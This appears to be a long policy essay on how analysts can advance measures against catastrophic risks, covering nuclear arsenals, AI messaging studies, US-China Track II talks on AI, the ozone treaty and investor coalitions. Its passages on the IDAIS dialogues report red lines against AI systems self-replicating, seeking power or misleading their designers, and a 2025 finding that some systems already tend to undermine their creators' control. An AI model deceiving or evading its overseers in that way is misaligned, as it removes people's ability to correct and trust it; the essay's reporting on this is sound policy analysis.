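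The biological weapons are the part most open to criticism. An international treaty has banned them since 1975, and a state that broke it would weaken a rule that protects everyone. Its laboratories could also switch to contagious diseases later, so a plan to prevent one catastrophe might make another more likely. Critics of very small arsenals object that 50 weapons shared among nine nuclear-armed states is five or six each, few enough that an enemy might hope to destroy them in a surprise attack. The limit of 50 also depends on uncertain estimates of how much smoke would rise and how badly crops would suffer.

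The general approach is better than this particular list of weapons. A military planner who refuses to discuss disarmament may still discuss how many warheads deterrence requires, or which targets would produce the most smoke. Preventing launches by mistake is even easier to discuss, since no government wants to start a war over a false alarm.

Mainstreaming has also worked here to some extent. Barack Obama's Nuclear Security Summits aimed to keep nuclear material away from terrorists, which almost every government wanted. Baum thinks they also strengthened the norm against using nuclear weapons. That seems plausible, but securing nuclear material doesn't address the missiles that are ready to launch.

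### AI safety through jobs, children and cyber security

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue for talking to the public about AI's nearer harms. They tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and chose the most and least compelling from each. Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk did worst.

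The result is useful to a campaigner who has room for one slogan, but it does not show that any message made people act. The method only ranks messages against each other, so even the lowest-ranked one could be fairly persuasive. In the focus groups, people worried about their jobs but rarely connected this to politics, and often thought that retraining was their own responsibility. Trippenbach and colleagues, some of whom work for a foundation that promotes public engagement on AI, expect concern about everyday harms to create demand for rules that also reduce the catastrophic risks. The whole strategy depends on that step, which their experiment did not test.

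Some critics of the extinction argument have the opposite worry, that it distracts people from harms AI is already causing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news items about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, or read nothing. The items about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third.

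Reading about existential risk did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which was borderline after adjusting for the number of tests (p = 0.051). In the third and largest, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be chance. Concern about present harms stayed high whatever people read. However, the experiments measured opinions just after reading, and a legislature with time for only one AI bill may still have to choose between immediate harms and existential risk.

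Cyber security is probably the best of the three ordinary concerns for this purpose, because some security measures also reduce catastrophic risk. Protecting models from theft makes it harder for a terrorist to get one, and tests of whether a model can break into computers are useful for judging whether it could escape human control.

Even so, interest in one risk does not always spread to another. In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, Segerie writes that Anthropic's Mythos model helped with cyber risks in meetings with ministers' staff, "but people stopped there". Segerie also reports that child safety was the main AI risk on the agenda at a recent G7 meeting. The ministers' declaration did cover cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, but not loss of control over AI.

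### When the popular measure misses the danger

The most serious problem with relying on ordinary goals is that they may lead to measures that do little about the worst cases. For example, someone who wants cleaner air near a coal power station can fit equipment that removes most of the sulphur and soot. This is much cheaper than closing the station and may save many lives, but the station keeps emitting carbon dioxide. Removing the sulphur also slightly increases warming, because sulphur pollution reflects some sunlight. To limit climate change, the station has to close or capture its carbon. Chan and colleagues give a household example, in which people who run air purifiers to protect their health use more electricity.

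Appealing to energy security has the same problem. Lindahl and colleagues asked people about renewable energy and efficiency, but a minister who wants secure energy can choose something else, as Germany did when it brought coal power stations back into use after Russia cut gas supplies in 2022. An analyst who had persuaded the government to put energy security first would have had little reason to object, because coal served that goal.

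For nuclear weapons, reducing catastrophic risk can conflict directly with stakeholders' ordinary goals. Baum notes that immediate disarmament might lower the risk of global catastrophe but lead to more small wars, if nuclear weapons deter them. A stakeholder could reasonably keep the weapons to minimise deaths in a typical decade, or give them up if the main aim is to avoid the worst war.

It can be less obvious when an AI law fails to address catastrophic risk. Age checks on chatbots may protect children, and retraining may help people who lose their jobs, but neither affects a dangerous model that a company uses only internally. Requiring companies to test models and report incidents could help with all of these problems, if the rules also covered unreleased models.

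So the objection is right about some measures and wrong about others, and analysts can usually tell which in advance. They should first work out which measure would reduce the catastrophic risk, then look for people who would want it for other reasons. Starting with a popular cause and hoping that it helps is much riskier. Analysts should also know which clause of a bill is essential to reducing the risk. A government can weaken most of a bill on AI incidents without much harm, but if it exempts unreleased models, the resulting law may protect consumers but do little to reduce catastrophic risk.

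Finding several ordinary reasons for the same measure may also help. *Public support for policies to improve population and planetary health* reports an experiment on policies to reduce consumption of alcohol, meat and high-calorie food, in which evidence of several benefits raised support more than evidence of one. A measure backed by several groups should also be more likely to survive if one loses interest.

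### How much to say about the catastrophe

Analysts who argue from someone else's goals still have to decide how open to be about their own. Segerie describes a joint submission to an international consultation by about ten civil society organisations, most of which had signed a call for "red lines" that AI must not cross. The submission repeatedly mentioned unacceptable risks but named none, not even cyberattacks. Its drafters wanted it to gain them access to officials, and feared that officials who disagreed about one risk would dismiss the whole document. Segerie's think tank, CeSIA, hesitated for two weeks and pushed for the risks to be named, then declined to sign and sent its own submission.

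Segerie thinks this kind of caution is common, and cites the 1,534 submissions to the UN Global Dialogue on AI. Only one mentioned "takeover", while 15 mentioned "superintelligence" and 518 mentioned "cyber". After a reader objected that the search was too narrow, Segerie checked 64 submissions that seemed to discuss AI pursuing its own goals. About nine of them, or 0.6% of all submissions, raised extinction, human disempowerment or something similar.

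These counts are poor evidence that people are hiding their views, because many organisations may be more worried about something else. Segerie's experience with think tanks is better evidence. Almost all the think tanks whose staff talked freely about extinction in private obscured it in public. CeSIA did this too, removing the page about risks from its website to look more institutional, which Segerie now considers a mistake.

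There are still good reasons to start with something stakeholders already want. If a measure is worth adopting whether or not AI threatens humanity, debating that threat is probably a poor use of a 30-minute meeting. Segerie accepts this approach for some first meetings. Baum adds that it can be disrespectful to expect people to drop everything because some research concluded that the far future matters more. A modest success may also earn the analyst a second meeting, though the first request has little value if nobody follows it with another.

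Segerie argues that a recommendation is brittle if nobody understands the reason for it, which is one reason to be candid with stakeholders. Suppose a ministry adopts incident reporting for AI as consumer protection. When companies ask to exempt models that no consumer uses, the request will sound reasonable, and nobody in the ministry will know why the exemption would defeat the measure's purpose.

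Concealing a concern about extinction can also damage the analyst's credibility. Most organisations that worry about extinction have said so somewhere online, and an official who discovers this after several meetings about child safety will wonder what else the analyst left out. Concealment also harms other organisations, because each one that keeps quiet makes the concern look rarer and the next one to mention it look stranger.

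Candour seems to do less harm than the joint letter suggests, at least with some audiences. More than 100 British parliamentarians supported ControlAI's statement, which mentioned extinction, and participants in Hoes and Gilardi's study still worried about present harms after reading about existential ones. Neither result shows how a sceptical diplomat would react to a first letter.

An advocate can open with a true reason the listener already cares about without hiding the main one. One reader of Segerie's essay suggested telling people who worry about racist AI that developers cannot reliably control how their systems behave, even when they want to. This takes the listener's concern seriously and also explains the catastrophic risk. With a treasury official, an analyst could spend most of the meeting on the cost of cyberattacks, mention in a sentence that the same safeguards matter for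 a much worse danger, and answer fully if the official asks what it is.

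## Unofficial talks between rival states

A government can accept everything in a briefing on catastrophic risk and still fail to act, because it fears that a rival would take advantage of its restraint. The rival may be failing to act for the same reason.

Suppose two states each choose between restraint and an arms race. Each values mutual restraint most, at 4, followed by racing while the other holds back at 3, a race between them at 2, and holding back alone at 0. If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, restraint is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Restraint is therefore the better choice only if p is above two-thirds. If each state thinks the other is 60% likely to hold back, both will race and conclude that they were right not to trust each other.

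Talks could help by raising p, but monitoring could help even if p stayed the same. If early warning of cheating let the restrained state catch up, raising the value of holding back alone from 0 to 1, the threshold would fall to one half and the same two states would hold back. But if each state likes racing alone best, valuing it at 5, racing is the better choice however much they trust each other. Talks would then have to change the payoffs, for example by producing an agreement on monitoring backed by a penalty.

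Officials are badly placed to start talks between rival states, because whoever makes the first offer reveals what their government might settle for, and opponents at home can call it weakness. Even private citizens worry about this. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) describe an unofficial visit they made to China to discuss AI, and they take care to say that common cause on its risks "is not a concession".

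### How a Track II dialogue works

In a Track II dialogue, influential people from rival states meet without speaking for their governments. (Track I is ordinary diplomacy.) They can suggest a compromise, and if it is badly received, their governments can truthfully say that they never proposed it.

Organisers start by choosing participants who are close enough to government that officials will listen to them afterwards, but free enough to depart from the official position. Former officials often meet both conditions. Kelly served twice on the staff of the US National Security Council, and Beall was the first director of AI strategy and policy at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. Elmgren, a researcher on China, had worked at OpenAI.

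The three spent six days in Shanghai and Beijing in April 2026, talking about the risk that people lose control of advanced AI. Kelly presented a method, borrowed from intelligence agencies, of agreeing in advance on the warning signs of a crisis and then watching for them. The method suits talks between rivals because both sides can use the same list without revealing much about their own systems. They spoke at two public forums, but had some of their most substantive conversations in hallways, over meals and in private meetings.

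Privacy matters because participants who expect to be quoted in a newspaper will repeat the official line. The Chatham House Rule, which the Cambridge researchers used for their workshop on biological weapons, is one common solution. But confidentiality also makes it hard for outsiders to check what the talks achieved.

Repeated meetings between the same people help because participants can find out whether what their counterparts told them last time was true. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman draws on seven years in one Track II dialogue about AI and national security. A single visit like the one in April can show that people are willing to talk, but not much about whether they are reliable.

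Finally, participants have to bring the ideas to their governments. They may brief officials, publish a joint proposal or return to government themselves. If they do none of these, the talks will have educated only the participants.

### The Cold War precedent

Scientists who want unofficial talks between rival states about AI often cite the Cold War as a precedent. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) credits coordination between scientists and governments with helping to avert nuclear war, but gives no example.

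The Pugwash conferences brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War, and reportedly played a part in the 1963 test ban and the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. Their influence is hard to confirm because a participant in private talks knows what they told a visiting scientist, but usually not why a minister later changed course. Good evidence of influence would include a conference paper that contained the idea before either government adopted it, and an official record of a policymaker receiving it. Even then, the idea could have reached a government directly from its own scientists, since those eminent enough to be invited often advise their governments anyway. How much the nuclear winter research that reached Gorbachev changed Soviet policy is similarly uncertain.

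In 1986, American and Soviet scientists agreed to place seismic monitors near each other's nuclear test sites. Monitors close to a site can detect weaker underground explosions than monitors on another continent. A state considering a ban on underground tests wants to know the smallest explosion it could detect, because its rival might cheat by testing anything smaller.

This case is more persuasive than most claims for unofficial talks because the monitors demonstrated verification in practice. They showed that instruments near a test site can collect data, and this evidence does not depend on a scientist's memory of a conversation. The project also weakened the argument that a rival would never allow such monitoring. In the example above, this is like raising the value of holding back alone from 0 to 1. But the project could not make a government want a ban or stop one that wanted to keep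 testing, however good the instruments were.

### Five meetings about AI

The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and Stuart Russell started the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in October 2023 with Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. They held the first meeting near Oxford, shortly before Britain hosted an intergovernmental summit on AI safety. Meetings in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London followed.

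In Beijing, the scientists proposed five red lines. No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, or unduly increase its own power. None should substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction, or autonomously carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses. No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other lines. The scientists wanted governments to register large training runs and to bar from their markets any country whose rules an international audit found inadequate. They also asked developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

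Words such as "unduly" and "substantially" are open to dispute, and a red line does little good if rivals can't tell when someone has crossed it. The scientists worked on this problem in Venice that September. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposes early-warning thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model might be close to a red line. If a model passed a threshold, its developer would have to present a quantitative argument that it was safe. The scientists also asked for research into how states could check one another's claims, such as through outside audits, software records and mechanisms built into AI chips.

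Participants in the talks met in Shanghai in July 2025 to discuss deception by AI systems, and concluded that some systems already showed the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' attempts to control them. The Beijing list had warned of this as a future risk 16 months earlier.

The April 2026 London meeting focused on terrorists, criminals and other non-state actors. According to the statement, printed in Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), these actors would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, even with minimal resources. The scientists asked governments and developers to agree on levels of cyber capability that would trigger testing and delay a model's release, and to put these in a legal compact rather than rely on voluntary promises. They also wanted mandatory screening of DNA synthesis orders.

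This was probably a shrewd choice of subject. The United States and China both lose if a criminal gang can shut down hospitals, so each has a reason to act even if it distrusts the other. But a developer that delays a release loses money and perhaps its lead. The scientists thought delays were especially important for models that anyone can download. The best of those models are Chinese, so the Chinese scientists who signed were asking for something that could hurt their own country's companies a good deal.

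### What the governments have agreed

Official agreement has been slower and narrower. The 2025 news article *Ai global red lines extreme risk united nations* mentions that the United States and China had already agreed that people, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the two governments agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026).

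When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, the US and Chinese governments announced a communication channel for AI incidents and an AI dialogue, with the next exchange due in November. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House calls AI "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for all AI. Neither sentence about the channel defines an incident. The two sides also planned a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), which carried an Associated Press report that the summit had produced no major breakthroughs.

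Donald Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The scope of the agreement is unclear because Bessent referred first to "any military decisions" and then to "major military actions", in remarks quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Letting a drone choose its own target in a small skirmish would violate the first version but perhaps not the second.

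| What the scientists asked for | Meeting | Nearest step announced by the United States and China |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting and contingency plans | Venice, 2024 | A channel for AI incidents |
| Red lines enforced through audits and market access | Beijing, 2024 | Human control of nuclear weapons and human involvement in major military action, with no audit |
| Ways to check another state's safety claims | Venice, 2024 | None at the 2026 summits |
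| A legal compact on delaying dangerous models | London, 2026 | None at the 2026 summits |

The incident channel resembles part of the Venice proposal, and the scientists had contact with Chinese officials. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* reports that participants presented their statements to senior officials after the Beijing and Shanghai meetings, and that the officials in Beijing "expressed enthusiasm". This is the organisers' account, and expressing enthusiasm does not commit officials to anything.

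Other things could also explain the channel. Prominent people in technology and politics had been calling for stricter rules for weeks before the September summit, and a hotline is an old idea that either government could have thought of on its own. Kelly and colleagues can't take credit for getting AI onto the May agenda either, since they were still in China when the press reported that it would be there. They may have helped people on both sides prepare for the discussion, as they claim.

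### Where unofficial talks break down

Participants may lack access to decision-makers. The signatories of the first four IDAIS statements include the chief executive of the Chinese AI company Zhipu and the head of research at ByteDance. Sam Bowman of Anthropic is the only signatory from the three leading American developers. An official from Singapore's government also signed, but no serving American official did, and IDAIS reports no meeting in Washington like the ones in Beijing and Shanghai. The series therefore seems to have had better access to the Chinese government than to the American one. Former officials such as Kelly and Beall could help fill this gap.

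Participants' access to government also creates a risk, because a government can use the talks for its own ends. It can decide who travels, tell them what to say and question them when they return. Scientists whose jobs depend on the state may be unable to disagree with it, in which case their signatures are weak evidence of what they believe. Foreign participants may then go home and report a consensus that doesn't exist.

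Governments also value talks as a source of information. Former American officials told Chow that official AI safety talks offer Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. This argument is a good way to win support for the talks in Washington, but it gives any Chinese official who reads it a reason to send people who will listen carefully and reveal nothing. The same suspicion can extend to unofficial meetings. One safeguard is to ask for something that takes effort and that the other side can check, as the seismologists did.

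For AI, this might mean a joint trial in which scientists from both countries try to confirm facts about a harmless training run. This would be harder than detecting a nuclear test, which shakes the ground far beyond the test site, because there is no comparable outside signal of what a data centre is computing. *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a commentary by Dong published by Tsinghua University, proposes that scientists in China, the United States and elsewhere work out independent checks that do not expose trade secrets or a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. If a trial worked, diplomats could discuss tested checks instead of each other's sincerity.

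Worsening relations can cut off contact just when it is most useful. Unofficial talks need visas, money and participants who aren't afraid of being called disloyal. So far, the American and Chinese talks on AI have continued despite tensions. NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) described a busy network of meetings in September, within weeks of American accusations that Chinese companies had copied American models. In November, the United States tightened restrictions on China's access to AI chips in the same week as the Shenzhen summit, but Trump and Xi still found something to agree on. Neither episode was as severe as a war or a blockade, which the meetings might not survive.

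The most common failure is probably that experts agree and nothing happens. Nobody is obliged to follow an IDAIS statement, including the companies whose staff signed it. Governments also have different priorities from their advisers. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide* reports that in the consultations before the United Nations' 2026 dialogue on AI governance, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The American speaker emphasised adoption and economic growth. More meetings between scientists who already agree about safety would not change governments' priorities, so some of the effort would be better spent on the ministries that disagree.

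### American and Russian arms control in 2026

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, noted that the two countries were without such a limit for the first time in decades. They also mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides discussed a successor.

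Little seems to have come of those six months. Vladimir Putin had offered to keep observing the treaty's central limits, but Trump declined, and the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, called for a new era of arms control that included China. In August, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that there was no dialogue between the two countries and that Russia saw no point in making further proposals (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). Russia had made a public offer, received nothing for it, and was now less willing to make another, which is the trouble with official offers.

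In late September the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that arms control talks with the United States should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). Trump, Putin and Xi met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen on 19 November, reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Daryl Kimball points out in an Arms Control Association editorial, *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), that these three countries, with Britain and France, had made the same statement in 2022 and had held a formal dialogue since 2010 without tangible results on disarmament. In early December there were still no negotiations.

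Kimball wants all five countries to freeze the size of their nuclear forces and promise not to add warheads to existing missiles and bombers. Satellites make it fairly easy to count missiles, but not the warheads inside them. Peskov expects any replacement treaty to need long and meticulous work by experts. American and Russian specialists could start some of that work unofficially, for instance by testing ways to count warheads without revealing how they are built. This would shorten the negotiations if the two presidents ordered them, but neither had done so by December.

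## Working with the companies and researchers who create the risk

Many of the specialists who could work out how to count warheads have spent their careers at the laboratories that design them. Reducing other catastrophic risks also depends on the people who create them. Chemical companies knew best what might replace the gases that were destroying the ozone layer, and AI developers can run tests on their own models that outsiders cannot. Companies can also change a product in months, while a treaty takes years. But a company may lose money if a government restricts it, and a researcher may lose funding or the work they are known for.

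Edward Parson, who wrote a history of the ozone treaty, explains in *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that the experts governments need are among a company's most valuable staff, and no company wants to lend them out to help regulate it. Companies that do take part usually give advice too vague to use, or argue that any change would be costly or futile. In 1979, two American studies that drew on industry surveys and interviews estimated the most the country could cut its use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) at any price, one at 25% and the other at 50%. After governments agreed on a treaty in 1987, world CFC production fell by more than 80% within a decade.

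### How DuPont came to support a ban

Manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators, air conditioners, foams and aerosol sprays. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland warned that the gases would rise into the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which protects living things from ultraviolet radiation. CFC makers responded with full-page newspaper advertisements questioning the science, and a trade magazine reportedly suggested that Molina and Rowland were Soviet agents (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018, *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances*).

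The first companies to break with the rest of the industry were users of CFCs. SC Johnson switched its sprays to other propellants and advertised the change. Competitors followed, and the United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. The switch was fairly easy because the alternatives were cheaper.

CFCs were harder to replace in refrigeration. DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, reported in 1979 that substitutes were possible in principle but would cost at least twice as much and need ten years of research. The threat of wider regulation receded soon afterwards, and DuPont and its competitors stopped that research within a year, according to Parson's reply in Grist (2011).

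In 1985 British scientists reported severe ozone loss over Antarctica, and the threat of regulation returned. In *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, Falkner (2005) describes how DuPont ended the industry's united opposition in 1986 by endorsing an international limit on the growth of CFC emissions. But Parson recalls that DuPont and other American producers objected loudly when the negotiations moved towards much deeper cuts. Governments agreed to a 50% cut anyway, in the Montreal Protocol of September 1987.

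In early March 1988, DuPont's chairman said that the evidence did not justify "dramatic CFC emission reductions". Three weeks later, the company called for a complete phase-out. The Los Angeles Times article *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* attributes the reversal to a new scientific report, which found that ozone had fallen by as much as 3% since 1969 over some densely populated areas. Three senators had also written to remind DuPont of its 1974 promise to stop making CFCs if they proved harmful, but the company said the letter had not affected its decision.

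DuPont sold about $600 million of CFCs a year, only about 2% of its revenue. CFCs made up 0.5% of revenue at Hoechst, the German producer that followed DuPont's lead. Both companies could afford to lose the product, and Hoechst was already moving out of cheap bulk chemicals.

### Whether the substitutes came first

A common explanation is that DuPont changed its mind about CFCs only after it had found substitutes to sell. Jehn (2026) gives this explanation, and Dialogue Earth notes that in 1980 DuPont patented a process for making the leading substitute. Mostafa Tolba, who ran the UN Environment Programme, suggested a similar motive. In a remark quoted in Greenpeace's case study *Du Pont*, he said that the patents on CFCs had expired and that a worldwide phase-out let companies sell new, more profitable compounds. If the substitutes came first, governments may not be able to get a company's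 cooperation until someone has invented an alternative to its product.

Parson says that this reverses the order of events. Companies made the important technical advances after governments had agreed to the 50% cut, and because of it. Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, tested the claim by comparing the number of American patents that mentioned any of 14 possible substitutes with the number on similar industrial chemicals unrelated to ozone. Patents on the substitutes were few and steady before 1987. The treaty increased them by about 400% by one estimate and 135% by another.

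Dugoua also looked for signs that companies had been hiding finished inventions. Companies with such inventions would have had good reason to patent them as soon as governments signed the treaty, but patents rose gradually over several years.

Both accounts are partly true. DuPont had known since the 1970s which molecules might work, but in March 1988 it still expected to need five years to test refrigerants for toxicity and build factories. By its own account, reported in MIT Technology Review's *Sustainable Energy*, it then spent $500 million on substitutes. DuPont probably hoped to beat its competitors to the new market, but it would have had little reason to enter that market without regulation. So governments can act before a substitute is ready, although it helps if the company thinks it can make one.

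### Company experts on the ozone panels

The Montreal Protocol provided for expert panels to advise governments as they revised it. The technology panel's organisers decided that private companies had most of the knowledge they needed. They set up a group for each major use, such as refrigeration, solvents and foams, and recruited mainly from companies that used CFCs. At first they excluded CFC producers, whom negotiators distrusted after years of obstruction, and admitted them in 1990, after the first report.

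The user companies sent good people because they needed help. They faced a 50% cut and expected a larger one, and even the biggest could not assemble as much expertise as a panel could. The panel also protected them from antitrust law, which might otherwise have stopped competitors from working together. Members learned where the market was going and got to know the best engineers at rival firms.

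To prevent biased advice, the organisers chose members who knew the same technology but had different interests. A company selling a substitute wanted a fast transition, while a company that would have to buy it wanted more time, and each knew enough to notice when the other exaggerated. Parson writes that the panel's estimates of what was feasible were usually accurate or slightly cautious.

Governments tightened the treaty as the panel's estimates improved. The table, based on Falkner's account, gives the dates for industrialised countries. HCFCs are substitutes for CFCs that still damage ozone, but less.

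| Panel report | What it considered feasible | What governments then agreed |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | Cutting the main CFCs by over 95% by 2000 | Phase-out by 2000 (London, 1990) |
| 1991 | Ending virtually all CFC use between 1995 and 1997 | Phase-out by 1996 (Copenhagen, 1992) |
| 1995 | Ending HCFC use by 2015, but at unjustifiably high cost | Phase-out by 2020, with ten more years to service old equipment (Vienna, 1995) |

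Some panel members could carry out their own recommendations. Halons, which were used in fire extinguishers, also damaged ozone, and about 90% of emissions came from testing and training. One leader of the halon group ran the US Air Force's phase-out, and another chaired the committee that set American fire protection standards for halon. Together they organised the research needed to end testing and training with halon. Governments then stopped halon production in 1994, two years before they stopped production of the other chemicals. Andersen and colleagues tell this story as insiders, since Andersen helped to lead the panels, but the early date supports their account.

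The table's last row is less encouraging. DuPont and other producers had invested heavily in HCFCs and lobbied to keep selling them. Falkner treats the late phase-out as a victory for the companies, and environmental groups complained that it served industry's needs. The panel may have been right about the cost, but many of the people best able to judge that cost worked for companies that would have had to pay it.

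Producers also preferred substitutes they could sell. For refrigerators they promoted HFCs, which spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. Greenpeace wanted manufacturers to use hydrocarbons, an existing technology they had rejected. In 1992 it persuaded a nearly bankrupt East German company to build ten hydrocarbon refrigerators. By 1996 hydrocarbon refrigerators had 90% of the German household market. Governments agreed to reduce HFCs in 2016.

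### What fossil fuels and AI lack

Parson proposed similar panels for climate change in 2002, but thought they would work only if the problem was narrow enough for a group of engineers to solve and the members' interests differed. Above all, companies had to expect regulation, because otherwise they would have little reason to send their best people. Few companies paid for emitting carbon dioxide then. Many now do, particularly in Europe, but the price is often low and governments sometimes abolish it.

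The most obvious difference between climate change and ozone depletion is the availability of substitutes. In 2019, Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times* argued that the best way to end greenhouse gas emissions was to develop profitable replacements for fossil fuels. Solar panels, wind turbines and batteries have since become much cheaper, so this condition is at least partly met for electricity and cars. But DuPont could sell a new refrigerant to its old customers, whereas an oil company has no special advantage in making solar panels, and oil is most of its business. A carmaker that can sell electric cars is a closer equivalent to DuPont.

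For AI, the substitute would be a model that does the same work without the danger. Developers can make a model refuse to help with a biological weapon, but nobody knows how to make a superintelligence safe, and the abilities that would make one dangerous are largely those that customers would pay for. AI is also nearly the whole business of OpenAI and Anthropic, so giving up their most capable models would cost them far more than giving up CFCs cost DuPont.

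Parson advised starting with the parts of a problem that meet the conditions. In AI, one such part might be protecting models from theft. Developers know the technology, cloud companies and chip makers share some of that knowledge but have different interests, and only the thief benefits from a theft. A panel could probably agree on good security standards. It would be much harder to get useful advice from developers on whether they should train a more capable model.

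### Investors and high-emitting companies

Where regulation is weak, investors can press the companies they own shares in to change. They usually begin by asking for something specific, such as an emissions target, in private meetings. If managers refuse, investors can propose a resolution at the annual meeting, vote against directors or sell their shares. Climate Action 100+, the largest coalition of such investors, started in 2017 and targets about 170 companies. By 2023 its members held an average of 19.5% of each company's shares.

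The best-known success rate comes from *Active Ownership* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2015), which covers 2,152 attempts by one large investor to influence 613 American companies between 1999 and 2009. The attempts concerned the environment, social issues and how the companies were run. About 18% succeeded, meaning that the company did what the investor had asked. Some companies would have done so anyway, so the investor probably caused fewer changes than this figure suggests.

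In *Can Investor Coalitions Drive Corporate Climate Action?*, Hastreiter (2025) compared companies targeted by Climate Action 100+ with other companies before and after the coalition began. The coalition affected only companies' emissions-reduction targets, and only among a group of companies it had chosen at its own discretion. An earlier version of the study found no effect on emissions or disclosure. The new targets were all medium- or long-term, so a manager could set them without having to make any of the promised cuts.

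Climate Action 100+'s *Progress Update 2025* (2026) is more favourable. It reports emerging evidence that companies approached by several investors over a long period are progressing faster towards their emissions goals. Hastreiter's comparison is more convincing because companies can make progress for many reasons, including cheaper renewable energy. The results on lobbying are slightly better. InfluenceMap's *Climate Positive Investors Are Driving Progress on Corporate Policy Engagement* (2025) found that 5% fewer of the targeted companies lobbied out of line with climate goals in 2024 and partly credits investors, but this figure has no comparison group either.

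A coalition's organisation seems to matter more than its size. Hastreiter found that the coalition's scale did not increase its influence. A company can easily ignore 600 signatories if none of them is responsible for following up. *Coordinated Engagements* (Dimson, Karakaş and Li, 2025) found that investors do well when one of them leads and others support it.

Many large members have left such alliances. In February 2024, the bond investor Pimco and the asset management arms of JPMorgan and State Street left Climate Action 100+, and BlackRock reduced its involvement. The six largest American banks left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance around the end of 2024, several big European banks followed, and the alliance closed in October 2025. A similar alliance of asset managers suspended its work in January 2025 after BlackRock withdrew.

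Republican politicians had accused the investors of conspiring against fossil fuels. In November 2024 Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, State Street and Vanguard, claiming they had broken antitrust law by using their shares to reduce coal production. The ozone panels had legal protection for this kind of cooperation, but the investors did not. Climate Action 100+ still had more than 600 members in July 2025. Since it had little measurable effect on emissions at its peak, the departures probably did not raise emissions much, but they showed how quickly investors can abandon voluntary pressure when it brings legal and political risk.

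### What researchers think of regulation

Researchers can influence a technology before it becomes a product that an investor or regulator could object to. In *Global Catastrophic Risk and the Drivers of Scientist Attitudes Towards Policy*, a companion to their study of policymakers, Nathan and Hyams (2022) report on 15 interviews with people working in AI or biotechnology. More than a third of the interviewees were at the top of their field, and four-fifths worked in the United States.

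Most of the researchers interviewed preferred research to policy. One senior AI researcher found governance "boring and distressing", and several interviewees said that their colleagues did not want anyone to govern their work. Yet the interviewees discussed specific reforms in detail and tended to present themselves as exceptions. They may have been, since researchers who agree to an interview about policy are probably more interested in it than their colleagues. Many scientists may also care about policy but not admit it to each other. A survey asking researchers for their own views and their guesses about their colleagues' views could help settle this.

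Interviewees often had more to say about a neighbouring field than about their own. A researcher used to the safety rules for made-to-order DNA, for instance, was amazed that protein design had none. Nathan and Hyams think this is a problem because a technology is easiest to change early, when its developers have the most influence but may not be thinking about its dangers. An analyst could use this pattern by inviting DNA specialists to review safety in protein design.

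Not everyone was hostile to regulation. One leading biologist complained that "we can't get anyone else to govern us". The biologist had helped to set up a consortium of companies that screen DNA orders for dangerous sequences, and had overcome opposition from people who argued that a company would bear no responsibility if it sold smallpox to a customer who released it. The consortium is largely voluntary and covers only about 80% of orders, so a customer refused by one company can try another.

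Interviewees mostly explained researchers' behaviour by money and careers. They thought scientists follow safety rules because funders require it, and that people with technical skills leave Washington for California for better pay. This suggests approaching funders, who can change the behaviour of thousands of researchers by adding a condition to their grants. This would work better in universities than in AI companies, which pay for their own research.

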